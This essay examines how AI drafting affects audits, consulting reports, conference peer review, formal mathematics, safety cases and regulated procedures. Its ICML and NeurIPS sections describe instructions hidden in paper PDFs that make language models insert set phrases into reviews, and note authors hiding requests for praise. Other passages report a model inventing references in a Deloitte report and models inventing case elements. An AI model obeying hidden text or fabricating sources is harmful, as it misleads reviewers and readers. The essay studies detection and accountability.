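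The standards seem adequate for AI that tests data, because a reviewer can ask about the inputs, the outputs and what the team did with them. They are weaker for AI that drafts judgments. The experienced-auditor test is whether an outsider can follow the reasoning in a memo, and a language model can make almost any reasoning easy to follow. CalCPA warns that under the private-company rules a note such as "AI tool was used" is not enough. It says the file must explain the significant judgments made in evaluating the tool's output, but a model can write that explanation too.

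Guidance could deal with much of this without a new standard. The junior could write down a rating and a reason before asking for a draft, and record any draft that differed from them. In the example, the manager would then have seen that the tool first rated refunds as higher risk and that the junior prompted it to lower the rating. This would take a few minutes per memo. A junior could still fill in the rating after seeing the draft, so the manager would need to ask about it occasionally.

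### Deloitte Australia's report on welfare penalties

These rules cover audits and related work, so they don't apply to most of an accounting firm's consulting. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia, for about A$440,000, to review the system that automatically penalizes jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. One of its criticisms was that officials could not easily trace the system's rules back to the law.

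Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and it turned out not to exist. He found more invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and alerted journalists. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August.

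The department replaced the report in early October. The new version kept 127 of the original 141 sources and removed the quotation. It also disclosed for the first time that the work had involved tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department licensed and hosted on its own cloud system. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, just under A$100,000. Both Deloitte and the department said the corrections did not affect the recommendations.

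Deloitte disclosed that it used the model to help work out whether the system's code matched its policy requirements. It did not say that the model had invented the references, so a reader cannot tell from the disclosure whether AI wrote the footnotes or which findings it influenced.

By July the report had passed whatever review Deloitte gave it before delivery, and the department had accepted and published it. It isn't publicly known whether anyone at either organization tried to look up the sources. Checking a small sample would probably have exposed the problem. If all 14 of the dropped sources were invented, someone who looked up ten references at random had a 66% chance of picking at least one, and someone who looked up 20 had a 90% chance. The check would have taken perhaps two hours on a A$440,000 contract. If Deloitte's team had filed a copy of each source beside the claim it supported,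 as auditors do with important contracts, they would have found that they had no copies of the invented sources to file.

Deloitte was accountable to its client through the refund, which was less than a quarter of the fee, but the refund gave the public no explanation of who had chosen the sources or why. Rudge noticed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, and he took this as a sign that the original claims had not rested on any particular evidence. The new sources may well support those claims, but the authors seem to have looked for them after the conclusions were published.

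## Peer review of and by language models

Rudge found the invented references after the Australian government had published Deloitte's report. Peer review is meant to catch such problems before publication. At a large machine-learning conference, several researchers referee each submitted paper. Each reads it, writes a report and gives it a score. An area chair, who is responsible for many papers, then relies heavily on the reports to recommend which to accept.

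In peer review, referees check the authors' reasoning, and the area chair checks the referees' reasoning. A model can now draft the paper, the referee report or both. The area chair has the harder job, because the only sure way to check whether a report is right is to read the paper and redo the referee's work.

### AI-generated reviews at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, makes its reviews public. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on every review of the papers submitted for 2026. The detector sorts text into five classes, from fully human-written through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews.

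ICLR had about 19,000 submissions, and each received about four reviews. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers had at least one and about 20% had two or more. Two AI-generated reviews may agree only because the same model wrote both, and an area chair who doesn't know this will count them as two opinions.

To estimate false alarms, Emi ran the detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT was released. It wrongly labeled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited and one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and it labeled none as fully AI-generated. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, false alarms would account for only about eight of the 15,899 reviews.

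This control is reassuring about human writing from before ChatGPT, but referees in 2025 may have picked up phrases from the models they use every day. It also doesn't test how well the detector separates heavily edited reviews from fully generated ones. If a referee read the paper, wrote ten blunt notes and had a model turn them into paragraphs, the review could end up in either class. Emi writes for Pangram, which sells the detector, and ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. But Pangram published its results for every paper, which helps others find mistakes.

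Emi also tried to find out whose judgment the reviews contained. Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores on average. Emi argues that the scores would have been the same if referees had used AI only to phrase their own opinions, so some must have let it judge the papers too. That may be true, but the referees who use AI could differ from the others. They may be less experienced or less sure of the subject, and so more generous whether or not a model helps them. Comparing reviews by the same people with and without AI would be a better test.

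ICLR responded by promising to penalize bad reviews. Its rules already required referees to disclose any use of a language model and take responsibility for what it wrote. The organizers said they would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine. They would act only if an area chair or a more senior chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. A referee who posted a review with such problems could have their own submissions rejected. Authors who received one could send the evidence to the chairs in confidence.

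This protects referees from a detector's mistakes and targets the reviews that do the most obvious harm. But a model can write a fluent, rather generic report that contains no false claims. The area chair would then have no evidence to act on, even if nobody had read the paper.

### Two policies at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to regulate how referees worked. Its program chairs set out two policies in the post *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). Policy A prohibits using a language model in reviewing at all. Policy B lets referees use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews. They may give the submission to a model only if the provider limits how long it keeps the data and doesn't train on it.

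Policy B is meant to keep the assessment human. Referees may not ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, a summary, key points, or an outline, or have it write the review. They may ask it to explain a difficult proof, but the explanation can make the proof seem sounder than it is, so some of the model's judgment can still affect the assessment. Under both policies, referees are responsible for everything in their reviews.

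The chairs had surveyed ICML's 2025 referees twice. They sent the second survey, which offered choices close to the final policies, to 500 people and received 74 replies. About 40% of respondents strongly preferred Policy A as referees, and about 30% strongly preferred Policy B. About half wanted to require Policy A for their own papers. About 40% said a ban on using models for writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop refereeing. These figures are rough because so few people replied, but they help explain why the chairs expected any single rule to alienate many people.

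Authors could require Policy A or allow Policy B, and referees stated which policy they wanted to follow. ICML assigned Policy A only to referees who had chosen it or said they would accept either. With each submission, authors also had to nominate one of themselves as a referee, called a reciprocal reviewer. An author who required Policy A for their own paper had to be willing to follow it when refereeing other papers.

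### How the hidden phrases worked

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) describes how ICML caught referees who broke Policy A. For each submission, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They then hid an instruction in the submission's PDF to include both phrases in the review. A person reading the page would not see the instruction, but a language model would.

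There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a referee is very unlikely to write the right two phrases by chance. The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging any Policy A review at 0.0001. A person also read every flagged review, partly because an honest referee who noticed the hidden text might quote it in a complaint. The organizers didn't use a general AI-text detector like Pangram's.

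They flagged 795 reviews by 506 referees. ICML removed the 51 referees who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and deleted all their reviews. For the other referees, it deleted only the flagged reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reciprocal reviewer for each had broken the rule.

The post originally attributed the 497 rejections to 506 reciprocal reviewers. According to a correction on March 26, only 398 of them were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The other 108 had also broken the rule, but had no such paper for ICML to reject. Some of the 398 must therefore have been the reciprocal reviewer for more than one paper.

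The flagged reviews made up about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, so the rate among Policy A reviews was higher. ICML also missed some cases. In its own tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate was 80%, referees gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the result for about 1,000 reviews, of which ICML flagged 795. That estimate excludes referees who reworded the model's text or removed the instruction. The 1% also can't be compared with ICLR's 21%, because the conferences had different rules and their detectors looked for different things.

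### What a match proves

A match is strong evidence that a model processed the paper and that some of the model's output went into the review. The organizers claim only this, and say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the referees' intentions. A match doesn't show who decided that the paper was weak or strong.

| What the referee did | Whose verdict it was | Hidden phrases likely? |
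|---|---|---|
| Gave the PDF to a model and pasted in its review | The model's | Yes |
| Read the paper, reached a view, and had a model write it up from the PDF and notes | The referee's | Yes |
| Asked a model for a verdict and put it in their own words | The model's | No |
| Read the paper and wrote the review | The referee's | No |

The test separates the first two rows from the last two, but an area chair wants to separate the first and third from the second and fourth. The chairs had said their top priority was to stop people from delegating the assessment of papers to models. They ended up enforcing a ban on using models, and use is easier to prove than delegation. Enforcing the ban is fair to the referees, since everyone under Policy A had agreed to it, but it does not affect the person in the third row.

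An area chair could learn more by questioning the referee during the discussion period, for example about which experiment would have changed their mind.

The penalty also fell on people who had not reviewed anything. A rejected paper may have had five authors, only one of whom wrote the offending review. ICML's approach gives co-authors a reason to nominate a conscientious reviewer, but they can't easily check how that person does the reviewing.

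### Objections, and the NeurIPS version

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), held in December, also used hidden instructions. It bars referees from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* gives two of the phrases models were told to use: "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper".

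Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, objects that a trap assuming bad faith damages the trust that refereeing depends on. He sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made the hidden instructions visible. When he first found them, he thought the authors were trying to manipulate their review, as some have done by hiding requests for praise in their manuscripts. He recommended rejecting the paper and changed his mind only after finding the same instructions in another one. He suspects that other referees have penalized innocent authors.

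Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she refereed. She says the method is poor and puts too much blame on referees for the wider problems of peer review. Her observation also affects the strength of the evidence, because a referee could write "The claims of the paper" without any help. If NeurIPS relied on the same few phrases throughout, its matches would be weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs.

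The NeurIPS organizers replied that they write to any referee who notices the instructions and ask them not to penalize the paper. They would not discuss the details because doing so would make the method less effective. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, calls hidden prompts viable and says researchers gave them "overwhelming support". He says people were tired of referees who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort.

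Auer's complaint about trust is weaker for ICML, where referees had explicitly accepted the ban. His practical objection is stronger, because a referee who marks a paper down without contacting the organizers never gets their explanation. NeurIPS could warn all its referees in advance. The need for secrecy is a weak reason not to, since ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people. NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count of its own matches.

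### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but authors tend to under-report it. OpenAI disclosed its use in August 2026, when it released ten mathematical results from an unreleased model. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the system generated the arguments and that people helped turn them into manuscripts. The company took responsibility for their correctness but said that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs came about.

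OpenAI thus took responsibility for the results but offered no one who could answer for the reasoning. A spokesperson told Scientific American (2026) that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Fournier-Facio, a critic quoted in the article, thought OpenAI should be held to those standards now that it was "fully participating in high-level research".

On October 6 OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, after giving the model about 4,000 problems to try. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The release included the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results,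 so readers could examine little of how the model produced the rest.

Ordinary refereeing could not keep up with this. A specialist who spent two weeks on each manuscript would need about 29 working years to review all 722. Some are very long, including a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more manuscripts that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Errors can spread quickly through a collection like this because the manuscripts build on each other. For example, the manuscript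 on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other results from the same release.

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence that Lean code protects against such errors, because two of the withdrawals followed from the first, and a single random error had about a 55% chance of starting in a paper without Lean code anyway.

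### What Lean checks

A better reason to trust Lean is how it works. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. It can't leave gaps for the reader to fill, as an ordinary proof does with phrases like "it follows easily that", and a wrong sign normally makes a later step fail. A reviewer doesn't have to know who wrote the proof or whether they understood it. Unlike a set of software tests, a Lean proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them.

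Formal checking also helps human authors. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It had problems that he believed he had fixed, and it eventually filled more than 500 pages. In November 2026 a formal version passed the check, so mathematicians no longer had to rely on his reasoning or on any referee's stamina. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages by many people. In doing so, it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers, most of which human referees had presumably read.

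The proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how much work Lean can save a reviewer. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a wave may focus very sharply at some moment but can't stay focused, so its average over time should be much less extreme. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension on October 18, 2026, using a new auxiliary equation, and had a Lean version of the proof the next day.

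The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how large a set must be if it contains a line segment of a given length pointing in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

Without Lean, a referee would have had to follow every step of an unfamiliar argument with no author to question. One wrong estimate could have invalidated the argument, and specialists might have needed months to be confident that there was none. With Lean, the referee can run the check and hardly needs the author's reasoning. The auxiliary equation may look unmotivated and the prose may be poor, but neither affects whether the theorem is true.

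### Whether the statement says what people meant

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct at a glance: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false because the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

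That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and people would notice the missing proof. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that are both prime. Suppose a model writes "or" instead of "and", so that only one of the two has to be prime. The proof is then trivial, since any such number is 2 plus something. Lean would accept it, and a manuscript could claim a verified proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

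For local smoothing, the reviewer has to check how the formal statement measures focusing, how much is gained by averaging over time instead of taking the worst moment, and whether the statement covers every dimension. In the usual version, a number *p* sets how much weight sharp peaks get, and for large enough *p* the gain is almost 1/*p* of a derivative. If a model proved only half that gain, the result would still be a theorem, but it would be too weak to imply the Kakeya conjecture in the usual way. Reading the statement takes expertise, but far less work than reading the proof.

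How much a person must read varies widely. Experts have checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and a statement that uses only those definitions can be very short.

| Formal statement | Code a person needs to read |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's theorem on the zeros of the zeta function | 9 lines, using Mathlib's own definition |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
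| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

AI wrote the library behind the second row, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the most irregular groups. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a list of all finite simple groups with one wrong entry would almost certainly be false, and so impossible to prove. This argument is weaker for theorems that a small mistake could weaken without making them false.

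Xena reports a more basic gap in the October release. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the post's author sees no reason to expect that the remaining results would fail a careful comparison of code and paper, though nobody had yet made one for many of them. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" on a paper therefore needs to ask which of the paper's claims the code proves.

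The same question arises for the six papers that OpenAI posted in December on four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is enough to disprove it. The papers also claim that infinitely many such counterexamples exist, and readers need grounds other than that Lean proof to believe this.

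Somebody independent also has to run the code. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's agents had written. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker can also contain mistakes, and Lean has had at least one bug that undermined its guarantees. But people can solve these problems once for many proofs, whereas a referee has to start again with each manuscript.

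### Correct proofs that nobody understands

A formal proof can be right while the paper that comes with it is nearly useless to a reader. The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems, and the proof came with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had understood any of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, found the Unique Games manuscript full of passages that were unclear or made no sense to her.

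Before Lean, an expert's confusion would have been a good reason to send a paper back, and a referee with only the manuscript might have rejected a correct proof. A referee could also accept a flawed written proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of OpenAI's written proofs differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways. A theorem may then be true even though the paper's argument for it is wrong, and someone who reuses a step from that argument could carry the mistake into new work. Referees should therefore review the manuscript and the Lean code separately.

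Reviewers also have to judge whether a result matters, which Lean cannot check. Leech and colleagues mention that the release covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had compiled that ranking. Whether other mathematicians build on a result is a better guide. OpenAI released its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May, and by August it had led to at least five papers by other researchers. Avigad and colleagues, seven specialists in formal proof, cite the disproof as an example of work done well.

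Their counterexample is a formal proof that a company called Math, Inc. generated with AI. It concerns how densely spheres can fill higher-dimensional space. A team of mathematicians was already formalizing the same result. They tried to tidy up the company's code, found this harder than starting afresh, and threw it away. The theorem had never been in serious doubt, so certifying it added little. The team wanted code that others could understand and build on.

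A proof checker also doesn't establish who deserves credit for the ideas, since a valid argument can borrow its main idea from a mathematician it doesn't cite. Avigad and colleagues report that uncredited borrowing was among the mathematical community's complaints about OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Although the written proof was mostly incomprehensible, few people doubted the result, since it came with Lean code.

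OpenAI has partly accepted the point about understanding. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which it published with the local smoothing proof on October 26, described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to make sense of the results. This reverses the usual order of peer review, in which authors understand their work before they explain it to referees. It may succeed with a famous conjecture that many people want to understand, but it is less clear who would volunteer for the several hundred lesser results. After AI settled a century-old problem in November, Brumfiel (2026) still asked in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* whether anyone would ever understand the answer.

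This kind of check would not work for most papers at ICLR and ICML. A typical one claims that a new training method works better than an old one, and no formal statement captures "better". Referees can rerun the code and confirm the numbers, but they also have to decide whether the authors gave the old method a fair chance, and for that they need to know what the authors tried and why.

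## Safety cases and safety procedures drafted by language models

No formal statement captures "safe enough" for a hospital pump or a railway signal, because safety depends on how the equipment fails and how people use it. Engineers in such industries put their reasons for considering the equipment safe into a safety case. The definition of a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires the argument to be defensible. The developer writes and checks the case before an outside authority decides whether to accept it. If a model wrote the argument, there may be nobody at the developer who can defend it.

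### One claim and its evidence

Many engineers draw their safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where a claim is a "goal", a step of reasoning is a "strategy" and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Written out as text, an invented fragment for a pump that delivers painkiller into a vein might look like this:

```
Goal G1: The pump does not give a harmful overdose.
  Assumption A1: The bag holds the drug at the strength
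                 the nurse entered.
  Strategy S1: Argue over each way an overdose can happen.
    Goal G2: The pump rejects any setting above the
             drug's limit.
      Solution Sn1: 400 test settings above the limit;
                    the pump rejected them all.
    Goal G3: The pump stops if its motor runs too fast.
      Solution Sn2: 60 test runs with a forced motor fault;
                    the pump stopped every time.
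```

An assessor asks at each link whether the lower lines are enough to support the line above them.

| Link | What the assessor checks | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sn1 to G2 | Whether the tests match the product | The tests used an older version of the software |
| Sn2 to G3 | Whether 60 runs are enough | 60 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5% |
| G2 and G3 to G1, through S1 | Whether these are the only ways an overdose can happen | If the tube slips out of the pump, the bag drains by gravity |
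| A1 | Whether the assumption holds on a real ward | A nurse hangs a bag ten times as strong, and the patient gets ten times the dose |

In the last two rows, a patient could still get an overdose even if every test result is genuine and both sub-claims are true. Safety engineers call reasons for doubt like these defeaters. *SmartGSN* (2024) quotes a broad definition of the term, covering any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in the case.

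*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the four stages of review in the GSN standard. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks its form for faults such as circular reasoning, checks that it is complete and unambiguous, and finally looks for defeaters. Each stage takes more effort and knowledge of the field than the one before. A model can easily write a draft that reads clearly and has the right form, so the last stage matters most when AI did the drafting.

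The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues describe reviewers having to extract the argument from such material, which can lead them to comment mainly on how it is presented. A polished AI draft gives those reviewers little to object to, and polish can hide flaws even from people who read slowly.

### What engineers find while writing

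One argument against having a model write the case is that engineers find hazards by writing it. To fill in strategy S1, an engineer has to list every way an overdose can happen. They might take the tube out of the pump, watch the bag empty, and have a clamp added that closes whenever the tube comes loose. Yu and colleagues also note that a safety case helps engineers decide which analyses to perform, which it can do only if someone starts writing it before the tests are over.

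Suppose the engineer instead gives a model the two finished test reports and asks for a safety case showing that the pump does not overdose patients. The request fixes the conclusion, and the reports suggest the two sub-claims. The model would probably produce something like the fragment above, perhaps with a fluent paragraph on why these two causes are the ones that matter. If the reports had covered two other causes, it might have written an equally fluent paragraph about those. The assessor learns little from the argument because it would have been convincing whichever causes the reports covered.

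People also argue toward fixed conclusions. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because someone assigned to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

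Knowing whether people or a model wrote the case is therefore not enough to tell an assessor whether anyone searched for hazards. If the engineers analyzed the hazards first and used the model only to write up what they found, they still get most of the benefit. An assessor can ask for the dated hazard analysis and for the design changes that followed from it, such as the clamp. These are better evidence of a search than the wording of the case.

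The engineers can also tell the model to leave gaps visible. In GSN, a hollow diamond under a claim means that nobody has finished supporting it. The diamonds in a draft show the engineers what work remains. Filling every gap with plausible text would hide that work from them and from the assessor.

### Asking a model to attack the case

Models may be more useful for finding objections than for writing the argument. Engineers who have worked on one pump for years tend to share blind spots, and a model can draw on what people have written about many other devices. Using a model also means that no engineer has to annoy the project manager by raising the objections in a meeting. A current model would very likely mention the draining bag, a well-known hazard of infusion pumps. It is less likely to know that a particular hospital stores two strengths of the drug in nearly identical bags.

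How much this helps depends on whether the engineers list hazards before they see the model's list. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pump has 20 hazards. The engineers find 14 alone, and a model finds 12, including three that the engineers missed. The combined list has 17. If the engineers instead start from the model's list and add nothing, they have 12, two fewer than they would have found alone. The model may also produce 40 worthless objections. Dismissing them at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, which is reasonable for finding three more hazards in a machine that can kill someone.

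A model's objection is also easier to accept safely than its reassurance. An engineer can test whether the bag drains without knowing how the model arrived at the idea. But if the model finds no further ways to cause an overdose, the engineer would have to trust that its search was thorough.

### Experiments with models as reviewers and drafters

Yu and colleagues tested four models on reviewing assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability. Each model reviewed four human-written cases from medicine, the car industry and computing, using each of the four stages in the GSN standard. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews. One researcher scored them all, following guidelines worked out with a colleague.

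The table compares the simplest prompt with the most detailed one, which gave the model steps to follow and an example of a finished review. Scores run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and each figure is an average over the four stages.

| Model | How informative its reviews were, plain prompt | How informative they were, detailed prompt | Its own rating of the cases, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
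| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The prompt made much more difference than the choice of model. However, the detailed prompt told the models to name each faulty element, describe the problem and suggest a repair, so some of the improvement may come from clearer reporting rather than from finding more faults.

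In one good result, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the safety case for a real painkiller pump design and identified that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no support. It recommended adding test results, a hazard analysis or clinical data. This would help a developer, but the gap was visible in the document. The invented fragment has no such visible gap, because its argument never mentions the draining bag.

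Some of the models' reviews also referred to elements that were not in the case, and some failed to list all the duplicate labels when the prompt asked for them. The researcher scored each model for coherence, which mostly measured how often and how badly it invented things. With detailed prompts, three of the models usually scored about 2 and GPT-4o about 3.

An assessor who runs several models may find little agreement to treat as confirmation. The models' average ratings were similar, but they agreed on individual ratings only about as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. These values make the disagreement look worse than it is, because the measure treats a 2 and a 3 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 and a 5, and most of the averages were close to 3. Still, an assessor shouldn't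 give much weight to a single model's score.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models can help with reviews but cannot yet replace human reviewers. Their evidence for the second claim is limited. Without a list of the flaws in each case, they could not measure what share a model found, and no human reviewers did the same task for comparison. Companies rarely publish real safety cases or the faults in them, but researchers could plant defects in a published case, as experimenters have done with code and medical drafts.

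The four models also came out between May 2024 and spring 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, and newer ones would probably misread far fewer labels, so the study can't show whether the models of late 2026 still need a human to correct their reviews. A more lasting limit is that all four were given only the text of the case, and no model can detect from the text alone that a nurse on the ward works around an alarm.

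Drafting experiments have a similar scoring problem. For *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo fill in standard argument templates for particular systems. Two of the researchers then rated the 40 cases from the most successful setup, giving credit for valid elements that the human experts' versions lacked. That is fair if the aim is to collect ideas, but an extra sub-claim adds to the argument only once somebody has evidence for it. If a model writes "Sn3: results of free-flow tests", an engineer still has to run those tests.

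Researchers have also tried using models for earlier stages of safety work. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), on medical devices, cites studies of whether models can carry out HAZOP, a method in which engineers ask what would happen if each flow or setting were too high, too low or reversed. Other teams have used GPT models to generate defeaters, or objections, which engineers then have to sort. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes scoring their quality automatically. This would save some of the ten hours in the earlier example. But if objections that resemble familiar ones score higher, the most unusual and valuable ones could end up at the bottom of the list.

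According to Yu and colleagues, a 2025 critical review by Graydon and Lehman found the existing research too thin to say whether models can do this kind of work. That still seems right for drafting and reviewing whole safety cases. Using models to generate objections now is easier to justify, because a bad objection mostly wastes time and is less dangerous than a bad safety case, which can lead to deaths.

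### Purolea's AI-written procedures

Drug manufacturers don't usually write safety cases, but US law requires them to have written specifications and procedures approved by an independent quality unit. In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic products, including some for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA reported its findings in a warning letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026).

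The company told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA rules. Nobody at the company had adequately reviewed these documents. The inspectors also found that the company had sold drugs without process validation, which means showing beforehand that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it hadn't known about this legal requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it.

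The FDA does not forbid AI drafting, but it requires the company to check that AI-generated documents are accurate and comply with the rules. It treats failure to check as a violation of an existing regulation on the quality unit's duties. If Purolea resumes making drugs and uses AI for this work, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI.

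This makes someone accountable for each document, but it wouldn't necessarily have caught the missing validation. A reviewer could find every sentence of the AI's procedures accurate and still not know that the law requires something they leave out. The letter also recommends that Purolea hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. This deals with the problem better, because a competent consultant would look for process validation whether or not any document mentioned it.

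AI was only part of what went wrong at Purolea. Inspectors also saw insects and filth in the building, and the company released products without testing them for harmful microbes. A company this careless might have written equally poor procedures by hand. AI may have made the failure harder to see, because it allows a small firm to produce a full set of official-looking documents without anyone learning the rules behind them.

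### Whether anyone reviews workplace procedures

Employers also use AI to write instructions for dangerous work, such as how to cut the power to a machine before repairing it. TRADESAFE, which sells equipment for this purpose, surveyed 514 US workers in September 2026. Tilo (2026) reports in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* that 399 of them could see how their workplace produced its safety documents, and 51% of those 399 said it used generative AI to help write them. Only 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who was accountable for errors in such documents.

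People in different jobs gave very different answers about whether anyone independently reviewed the AI drafts.

| Respondent's role | Reported independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Leaders may know of checks that other staff don't see, as TRADESAFE's vice president suggests. That could explain the frontline workers' answers, but it is a poor explanation for the safety professionals' answers, because they would normally do the checking or know who did. Safety professionals may apply a stricter meaning of "independent", or leaders may be assuming that a review took place. The survey results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, and Tilo does not give the number of people in each role.

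Thirty-six percent of respondents had come across AI-written safety documents that were outdated, unclear or missing a step, and 3% reported a serious injury linked to such an error. There is no comparable figure for documents written by people, which can also be outdated and vague. TRADESAFE also has a commercial interest in workplace safety, so these figures are more useful as a reason to look for errors than as an estimate of how common errors are.

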